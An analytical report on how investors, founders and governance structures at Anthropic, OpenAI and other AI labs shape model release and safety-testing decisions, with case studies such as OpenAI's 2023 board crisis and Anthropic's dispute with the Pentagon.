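By September 2026 the charter gave the investors' director only one special power. If the board issued certain kinds of stock without that director's approval, such as shares for a new employee plan, provisions protecting investors from dilution would apply. loops thinks a separate agreement, also unpublished, probably gave the director other powers. None of this gave the director a right to force a release, though the director could use the power to make a share plan more expensive as leverage in negotiations. Since the listing, investors have had no reserved board seat.

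### Who can overrule the trust

The trust is the only body outside management that can replace a majority of Anthropic's board. It has five seats and had filled four of them before the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, and investors have no part in the choice.

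Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, according to Zinner, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee.

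The trust's influence over a release is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That process is slow for a decision a lab can make in nine days. The board has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that a decision about a dangerous model must go to the board.

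The trust is also less secure than it appears from its four seats. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter, which requires the trust's agreement, as well as supermajorities of several share classes, to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. loops therefore concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

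In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees would probably do this by voting their Class E shares. According to Popular AI, these shares carry votes on specified protections, and the prospectus cover mentions only "certain limited matters". The trust's level of protection depends on the majority required. If 40% of employees sided with the trustees, the founders could overrule the trust under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

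Under the 2023 arrangement, outside stockholders could help make up the supermajority. If Mowshowitz is right, an override now needs only founders and employees, which leaves outside investors out. Return pressure could still influence the decision, because employees who own stock also gain when its price rises. Even without a formal vote, employees can force a board to act, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, when nearly all of its 770 staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2026).

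### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus cover doesn't rank these three. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if providing that benefit becomes costly.

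Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, though in a listed company they need just $2 million of stock, or 2% of the shares if that is worth less. An accelerationist fund could sue over a delay, or a pension fund over a hasty release, but either would probably lose. The directors only have to show that they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

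The duty therefore frees directors from investors more than it binds them to safety. According to the law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by ABC News, Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The same freedom would protect a board that held back a profitable AI model, and also a board that released one early because it sincerely believed that delay would cause deaths.

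*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warns that AI models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that it may get worse at measuring whether its models are aligned. It also concedes that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A lab that caused one would probably have too little money to pay for the harm. These warnings are weak evidence of what the founders believe, because disclosing a risk also makes it harder for shareholders to sue if the risk comes true.

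The filing is more optimistic about the relation between safety and profit. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes its claim that Anthropic's culture makes frontier capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". That may often be true, since customers pay more for reliable models. If it were always true, no lab would have to choose between testing and revenue, and investors' beliefs could hardly matter. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make it sound like a normal company.

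Anthropic has borne at least one such cost. Nolan recounts that it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could drive customers away. The refusal counts as a release decision here because it concerned who could use a model and under what limits. It also predates the founders' 50.1% vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, so they evidently didn't need them to turn down that business.

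Anthropic concedes least in its prospectus on slowing down alone. According to Mowshowitz, it agrees to embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) but makes its other proposals for pacing AI depend on the whole industry joining in. Its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The company itself therefore names competition as the constraint. Yet on November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, Dario Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. The founders were still free to change the policy described in the prospectus.

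### OpenAI and the labs with a dominant founder

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker explains that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. The investors who own most of the company therefore elect none of the directors. Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive, but he doesn't control OpenAI in the way Anthropic's founders control Anthropic, because the foundation could replace the directors he answers to.

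OpenAI's rules for a release are also clearer than Anthropic's. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, but it cannot order a release. The power to halt releases is part of an agreement with California's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring.

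Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that the commercial company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance its mission against stockholders' interests. A director who shortened a safety test because a funding round was approaching would break the rule, though that motive would be hard to prove.

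The people applying these rules may still care about profit. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its formal power to fire Altman in 2023 but couldn't prevent his return.

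Mark Zuckerberg can settle any ordinary shareholder vote at Meta. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts his share of the votes at about 60%, and reports that Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to its annual reports. None of these companies has a body like Anthropic's trust, which elects directors without the founders' votes. Outside investors also buy their shares for things that have little to do with AI safety, such as advertising revenue or rocket launches, so a fund with strong views about testing windows would have little influence among their shareholders.

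Private labs disclose much less. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has no duty to publish its agreements with investors. Some terms at Thinking Machines, the lab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reached the press in 2025, when a16z led the lab's first funding round, of about $2 billion. Murati reportedly has a board vote that outweighs the votes of all the other directors combined. If so, a16z, the venture firm most closely associated with accelerationism, invested in a lab whose founder can overrule it.

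| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | What outside investors can block by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; the founders' share decides the other three | A board majority, so the trust's four directors if they agree | Nothing the founders agree on |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | No appointment of a director |
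| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 60% of votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Nothing Zuckerberg supports |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; Musk has significant voting power | The board | Probably little that Musk supports |
| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders; Page and Brin have just over half of votes | The board, which the two can replace | Nothing both founders support |
| Thinking Machines | Not public | Murati's board vote reportedly decides | Not public |

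### How founder control affects the evidence

No outside investor at these companies has the votes to force a release, except possibly at the private labs. This makes it less likely that investors influence release decisions, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because founder control can affect it in three ways.

Founders with control choose their investors and also set the testing window, so their beliefs can confound comparisons between labs with different investors. In a hypothetical group of eight founder-controlled labs, four have hurried founders who test for 10 days, and four have cautious founders who test for 30. Accelerationist funds back three of the hurried labs and one of the cautious ones, and neutral funds back the rest. The labs with accelerationist money then test for 15 days on average and the others for 25, even though no investor has changed how long any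 lab tests. The gap disappears when hurried founders are compared only with other hurried founders. Making that comparison requires knowing what each founder believed before the investors arrived.

Founder control also prevents other shareholders from influencing decisions. If a study found that accelerationist shareholders made no difference at Meta, the reason could be that they did not want to change the company's tests, or that they did but had too few votes. The finding would be weak evidence of what the same people would do on the board of a lab they controlled. Cautious shareholders, such as a pension fund that wanted Meta to test its models for longer, would be blocked in the same way.

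The third possibility is that founders have control because investors gave it to them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the arrangement, and it was in the charter by the time the company listed. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives the usual argument for such structures, which is that leaders can plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price. Investors might accept that argument, or they might want the shares enough to approve the arrangement anyway.

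Founders might also accept a lower valuation, such as $190 billion instead of $200 billion, to avoid giving a fund a veto. In a $10 billion round, that costs the existing shareholders about $0.5 billion, which may seem cheap to founders who value their independence. When investors are competing hard for shares, founders may be able to refuse the veto without lowering the valuation.

The figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter are consistent with this. Of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This gap is not good evidence that founder control raises returns, because the companies that investors most want to own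 are the ones that can insist on it.

An accelerationist fund might give up control more readily than a neutral one if it trusts the founder to move fast. The deal at Thinking Machines fits that idea, although any sought-after startup might have won the same terms. If the idea is right, an investor's beliefs could shorten safety tests without the investor asking for it. For example, an accelerationist fund might waive a veto that a neutral fund would have used to bargain for a six-week test, leaving the founder free to test for nine days.

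If an investor's belief is part of the reason a founder has control, comparing only labs with equal founder control removes some of the belief's effect from the result. Researchers would normally make this comparison to keep differences in control from distorting their findings.

### Leverage without votes

Votes may understate investors' power, because a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars depends on investors' willingness to provide it. Founders can win every shareholder vote and still run out of money. They may also drop a plan that would alarm investors before anyone objects, and that kind of influence would not appear in a charter.

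Anthropic's spending plans lend this argument some support. Zinner reports that the company has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions.

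Some of the money has also come with conditions. In June, Nolan (2026) reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's products. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of shares in November. Contracts like these also specify what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom therefore has rights as a supplier that its non-voting shares don't give it. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

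For the next year or two, though, Anthropic doesn't look short of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is burning billions. The offering and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion more. The two sums together are about three and a half times what falls due in the twelve months. The sale also weakened some of the conditions, because Google and AMD paid upfront $12.5 billion that Anthropic would otherwise have had to draw later, on their terms.

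Unless its revenue grows a great deal, Anthropic will have to go back to investors to meet its longer commitments, well before it has paid $900 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and most of that goes on running the business. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them make investors put in more money.

Even so, the investors with the most leverage over Anthropic are mostly companies that sell it chips and computing power. AMD's terms reward Anthropic for taking delivery of hardware, regardless of what it does about any particular model. A lab that trained more slowly might need that hardware later and so get the money later, which gives it a reason to keep growing. AMD would want those terms even if nobody there held accelerationist views.

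## Recorded episodes of investors trying to change a lab's course

Charters leave out most of what investors say to founders, but journalists and the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* have revealed some of it. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case still made many emails, text messages and depositions public, a lot of them about Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

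Such documents show what investors did more clearly than why they did it. Political scientists address this problem with process tracing, a method for working out what caused a single event. The researcher lists rival explanations, asks what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that only one of them predicts.

Suppose an investor emails a founder to say that the investor's stake is in danger. If 90% of profit-seekers and 80% of accelerationists would send that email, it shifts even odds only to 53–47 in favor of a profit motive. An email asking the lab to skip a safety test on a free research model would be much stronger evidence. If 40% of accelerationists but only 2% of profit-seekers would send it, even odds become 20 to 1 in favor of an ideological motive.

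| Explanation | What the evidence should contain |
|---|---|
| Investor belief | Investors ask for faster releases or less safety work even when it earns them nothing |
| Return pressure | Investors with the most to lose push hardest, and stop when their money is safe |
| Founders' beliefs | The founder wanted the outcome first, or holds out against investors at a cost |
| Competition | People argue from what a particular rival would gain |

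### OpenAI, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

By the weekend several investors were trying to reverse Altman's firing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* named the venture firms Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, and said they were trying to protect their investment. Beltran (2023) gave the same reason, writing that OpenAI might become worthless if Altman moved to Microsoft. Some of the firms considered suing the board.

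Thrive and Khosla had a lot to lose from Altman's departure. Thrive was about to lead a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders, here mostly OpenAI's employees. The offer valued the company at $86 billion. At that valuation, Khosla's original $50 million investment was worth $4.3 billion, according to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*. Thrive had not yet sent the money for the tender, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next, NDTV reported. Thrive could make that threat without any votes, and the threat gave employees who were waiting to sell a financial reason to want Altman back. After he returned, the sale was again set to go ahead, according to The Information.

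Microsoft used a different kind of leverage, an offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. It set up a subsidiary over the weekend and announced the hiring plan on Sunday night. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that taking in the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion. The offer made it credible that OpenAI's staff would leave, although Nadella called it "definitely not my preferred thing." Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the existing board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat.

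On November 21 Altman agreed to return under a new board. Two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. Microsoft later gained a nonvoting observer seat.

Return pressure would explain most of this, but an accelerationist with $4.3 billion at stake would probably have acted much the same way, so the campaign alone can't rule out belief as the motive. The choice of new directors is more informative, because Microsoft's executives discussed the candidates with Altman by text message. In an unredacted version of the thread that GeekWire published during the trial, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested the investor Bing Gordon, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both candidates because of their links to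 Microsoft's competitors.

That explanation was convenient for Nadella, who was defending Microsoft in court. His remark about Amazon is better evidence because he made it at the time and in private. An investor who wanted a board that would speed up releases would likely have asked what the candidates thought about AI risk, but the published exchange is about temperament, management experience and rivals. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem. Either an accelerationist or someone who just thought the board had handled a firing badly could have given that answer.

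Nadella's other stated reasons also concern competitors and customers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to keep Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also had to reassure Microsoft's customers that the service would continue. In testimony quoted by The American Bazaar, he said a mass departure of staff would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft."

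Among the investors, Vinod Khosla came closest to arguing from belief. In an opinion article that week, he wrote that the board's misapplied effective altruism could have set back the world's progress toward AI's benefits. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI risk. Khosla's argument resembles Andreessen's claim that delay leads to deaths, but he made it years after his firm had invested, when billions of dollars of its money were at risk. He also posted that Khosla Ventures would back Altman "in whatever he does next," according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*, which suggests loyalty to a founder at least as much as a view about how fast AI should develop. Axios adds that venture capitalists on both sides of the argument about AI have similar incentives, and that stating their values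 publicly helps them attract startups.

Andreessen Horowitz, the firm best known for accelerationism, also owned OpenAI shares. Sacra lists it among the investors who bought in during 2021 and whose stakes had since risen 4.3-fold on paper. Andreessen had published the Manifesto a month before the crisis. If ideology had driven the campaign, his firm would have been an obvious leader, but the press named other firms. This is weak evidence against ideology as the motive, because the firm may have had a small stake or worked quietly.

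Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she had feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A request for his return is therefore weak evidence of accelerationism, even though it strengthened a fast-moving chief executive.

Altman's own wishes explain a good part of what the investors asked for. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that he told them he wanted a new board and governance structure if he came back. He started the text-message discussion of board candidates and proposed the final three directors: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the last of whom had been on the old board. Microsoft may have kept rivals' allies off the board, but it didn't get everything it wanted. Its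 president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers anyway, and Summers joined.

The motive was probably mostly financial, but the change of directors could still have affected safety work. McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's structure was built "to resist pressure from investors," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In a Harvard Law paper that Fortune described in June 2026, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter count only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose guardians used that power in 2023 and lost.

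Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. About a year later, OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of highly capable AI. The sequence is suggestive, but her testimony does not connect the decision to the new directors or to an investor. OpenAI was already moving from research toward products before the crisis. Scott described part of that shift in an email during the crisis weekend. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of that email. In his account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was increasingly at odds with Altman, partly because the success of ChatGPT and other products had drawn staff and computing chips away from research. Customer demand alone could have drawn those resources away.

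### What Microsoft asked for before the crisis

In documents from earlier years, investors ask about revenue and timing more directly. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. This is good evidence of return pressure, but it rests on Altman's account of what Microsoft wanted, and chief executives sometimes cite investors to motivate staff.

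In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella answered that "sooner is best." The paid version came out on February 1, after a short delay for legal reasons. An investor had asked a lab to hurry a launch, but only of a subscription to a product that millions of people already used for free. A profit-seeker would want that subscription as soon as possible, while an accelerationist who cared about public access should have cared more about the 50 million people OpenAI had turned away because it lacked computing power. Altman gave that shortage as his own reason for rushing.

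Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman. Microsoft was an investor, but it was also a distributor with its own products to sell, and a distributor with no shares in OpenAI would have had a similar reason to hurry. Nobody has produced a message in which Microsoft argued that the review was pointless or that delay would harm the public.

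In the other known disputes about release procedures, the pressure came from inside OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT without telling Toner or McCauley, who learned about it on Twitter. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Murati said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony is about Altman's conduct and doesn't mention a request from any investor, though he might have been in a hurry because of investors.

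### Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons drew its investors into a dispute over safety restrictions. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk," which he said would stop military contractors from using its technology in any part of their business.

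Amodei discussed the problem with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about solutions. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, the investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. Some complained that Amodei had antagonized officials instead of cultivating them.

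The investors' main concern was the effect on other customers. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue. Revenue was running at $19 billion a year, and about 80% of it, or $15 billion, came from sales to businesses. Losing 2% of those sales would have cost more than losing the contract. The investors also worried about future share sales, including the IPO. The talks concentrated on avoiding a ban that would reach every Pentagon contractor, which is consistent with return pressure.

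It is less clear whether anyone asked Anthropic to give up its restrictions. An investor could want a calmer negotiation and still want the restrictions to stay, especially since OpenAI had just reached a Pentagon deal that, by OpenAI's account, contained the same ones. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to surrender without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted, which would make keeping the restrictions the profitable choice too.

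Six investors who spoke to Mathews for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026) were divided over the dispute. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that Anthropic had aired a national security matter in public, and said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, but said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

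Russell and Hable are the best evidence in this episode that investors' beliefs can differ from their financial interests. Russell criticized Anthropic's handling of the dispute even though he expected no real harm to its business. Hable would have supported the company even if he lost money. But Russell's reason was geopolitical, and he respected Anthropic's positions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so he is a poor example of an accelerationist. A fifth investor, who spoke anonymously, said safety mattered commercially because large language models would never succeed if people couldn't trust them.

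These investors' opinions probably mattered less than those of the largest shareholders, who said little in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon sells a lot to the government, so its caution doesn't show that Jassy disliked the restrictions. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon to oppose the designation, but its letter didn't name Anthropic. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

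Anthropic didn't yield on either restriction. In early March it was still refusing the Pentagon's terms and promising to challenge any designation in court, and its October prospectus still listed the dispute as a business risk. Amodei told investors that the company would keep working toward a solution, which was roughly what they had asked for, but talks with the Pentagon were already under way.

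The founders' own beliefs explain this outcome best. Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon since at least December, well before the clash made Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. That surge in popularity may have helped Anthropic hold out, but it can't have caused the original refusal unless the founders expected it. Anthropic's mix of investors probably softened the pressure too. Mathews notes that many early backers had ties to effective altruism and that others were in Europe, where the US military is less popular.

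### Dustin Moskovitz and the slowdown that an investor wanted

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and had been a non-voting observer on its board. He is also the largest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the New York Times published a statement in which he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing," that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the statement.

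No other episode separates an investor's beliefs from his financial interests more clearly than this one, although the belief here is the opposite of accelerationism. Moskovitz had little financial reason to say what he did. A slower Anthropic would probably have been worth less, at least in the short run, and a profit-seeking shareholder would have welcomed a sale that raised more than $80 billion. The couple had also moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it.

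The claim that Moskovitz tried to delay the offering has much weaker support. His statement asks for slower AI development and doesn't mention the date of the listing. Anthropic did postpone marketing the shares in September, until mid-October at the earliest, Calcalist reported, citing Reuters. But companies often adjust such plans, and the postponement came two months before his statement and has no known connection to him.

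OpenAI had already postponed its own listing, which Altman called "ill-advised," according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). The delay meant OpenAI's investors lost an early chance to sell their shares on the stock market. Either they agreed with Altman or their wish to cash out didn't determine the decision.

Anthropic went public as planned on the day of Moskovitz's statement. Its later decision to delay training its next model can't be credited to him without further evidence, because Amodei had been calling for an industrywide slowdown for months and might have made the same decision without pressure from an investor.

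The founders may have chosen investors who already shared their views. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who backed Anthropic's first funding round, has written that he thinks the founders didn't want venture investors' profit motive to play a big part in their initial strategy. He also thinks they could have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that 21 venture firms turned Anthropic down, though Tallinn may be right that a few well-known researchers would have found another investor. He also has a motive to believe this, because it would mean that his investment did little to speed up AI.

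Moskovitz's experience suggests that a seat at board meetings isn't enough to slow a lab down, even for an investor the founders trusted. An accelerationist board observer might find it just as hard to speed one up. The two cases differ somewhat, because hurrying would usually bring in more revenue than slowing down.

### Conditions attached to the money

An investor can also write its demands into a contract. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions," such as changes to the company's structure, payments to investors and mergers. These decisions needed the consent of investors holding a majority of the contributed capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. It could therefore block a restructuring by itself, but its approval rights didn't cover model releases.

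The right became valuable in 2025, when the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank led a new investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's account of the documents, SoftBank's financing depended on OpenAI converting its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation by the end of the year. The conversion required Microsoft's consent. It was completed on October 28, within SoftBank's deadline, and left Microsoft with 27% of the company and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services.

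OpenAI's older structure capped what investors could earn, so a profit-seeking investor would want the conversion regardless of any opinion about AI. Its effect on safety was mixed. The demand for returns led indirectly to a new legal check on releases, because OpenAI had to accept conditions from state attorneys general to get the conversion approved, including the safety committee's power to halt a release.

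The same deal also removed one way for OpenAI's board to keep a very powerful model out of commercial hands. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if the board had declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. The new agreement leaves that declaration to an independent panel, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 whatever the panel decides. Microsoft would have wanted this change to protect its investment, whatever it believed about the speed of AI development.

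Musk's departure from OpenAI is an earlier case of a funder who didn't get his terms. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. OpenAI says he agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, and that talks broke down when it refused to give him full control. He left in February 2018, and Microsoft became the main backer the following year. Musk had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, while Microsoft's executives were worried about falling behind Google. Microsoft's money came with commercial expectations, including the 2022 revenue target, so a change of funder can change the pressures on a lab. But OpenAI also needed far more computing power by then, and almost anyone who could pay for it would have wanted something in return.

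Refusals to invest on principle are harder to document. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and safety views, take part in work that might increase the danger, or become biased by owning shares. This refusal came from concern about AI risk and had little effect on Anthropic. The opposite case would be an accelerationist fund refusing to back a lab because it tested its models for too long, but no fund has publicly described doing so. The firms that turned Anthropic down early on would be examples only if its caution put them off, and the rejections alone don't show whether they objected to that or to the price.

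### What departing staff blame

People who leave a lab can sometimes explain its decisions more freely. Campbell complained that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination, she accepted that such products require huge amounts of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Sutskever, who left in 2024, told the same court that without funding "there is no big computer." Both witnesses treated money as central but disagreed about whether OpenAI had any choice. Sutskever had spent years trying to build the most capable models, so he was in a better position to judge what that took.

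McCauley blamed Altman's conduct. She said that he had resisted oversight and lied, that senior leaders had raised concerns, and that the board doubted whether it could trust what he told it. Her account fits the explanation that founders drive a lab's behaviour, although a chief executive under pressure from investors might also withhold information from the board.

More recent departures are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken," Digital Market Reports wrote. Such broad criticism could reflect haste caused by investors, revenue or rivals. Coxon criticized both companies, which slightly suggests a shared cause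 such as competition, but both also need enormous sums of money.

### Accelerationists and the missing requests

None of these episodes shows an accelerationist investor asking a lab to release a model earlier or do less safety work. Khosla wanted a particular chief executive back, Nadella wanted a subscription plan sooner, and Anthropic's investors wanted better relations with the Pentagon. Only one investor publicly asked a lab to change its speed on principle, and that investor wanted it to slow down.

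This absence is stronger evidence the more likely such a request would be to become public. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an accelerationist investor has at some point asked a lab to shorten its tests. If 20% of such requests become public, finding none lowers that probability to 44%. If 80% become public, it falls to 17%.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI up to 2023 are closer to the second case. Musk's lawyers had access to internal messages and a strong motive to publish any that showed an investor pushing safety aside. They chose exhibits to help Musk, so they may have left out evidence that investors urged caution, but a demand for less testing would have helped their case. The published exhibits contain no such demand, which is some evidence that investors didn't make one. That evidence is stronger for Microsoft than for the venture firms, which weren't defendants.

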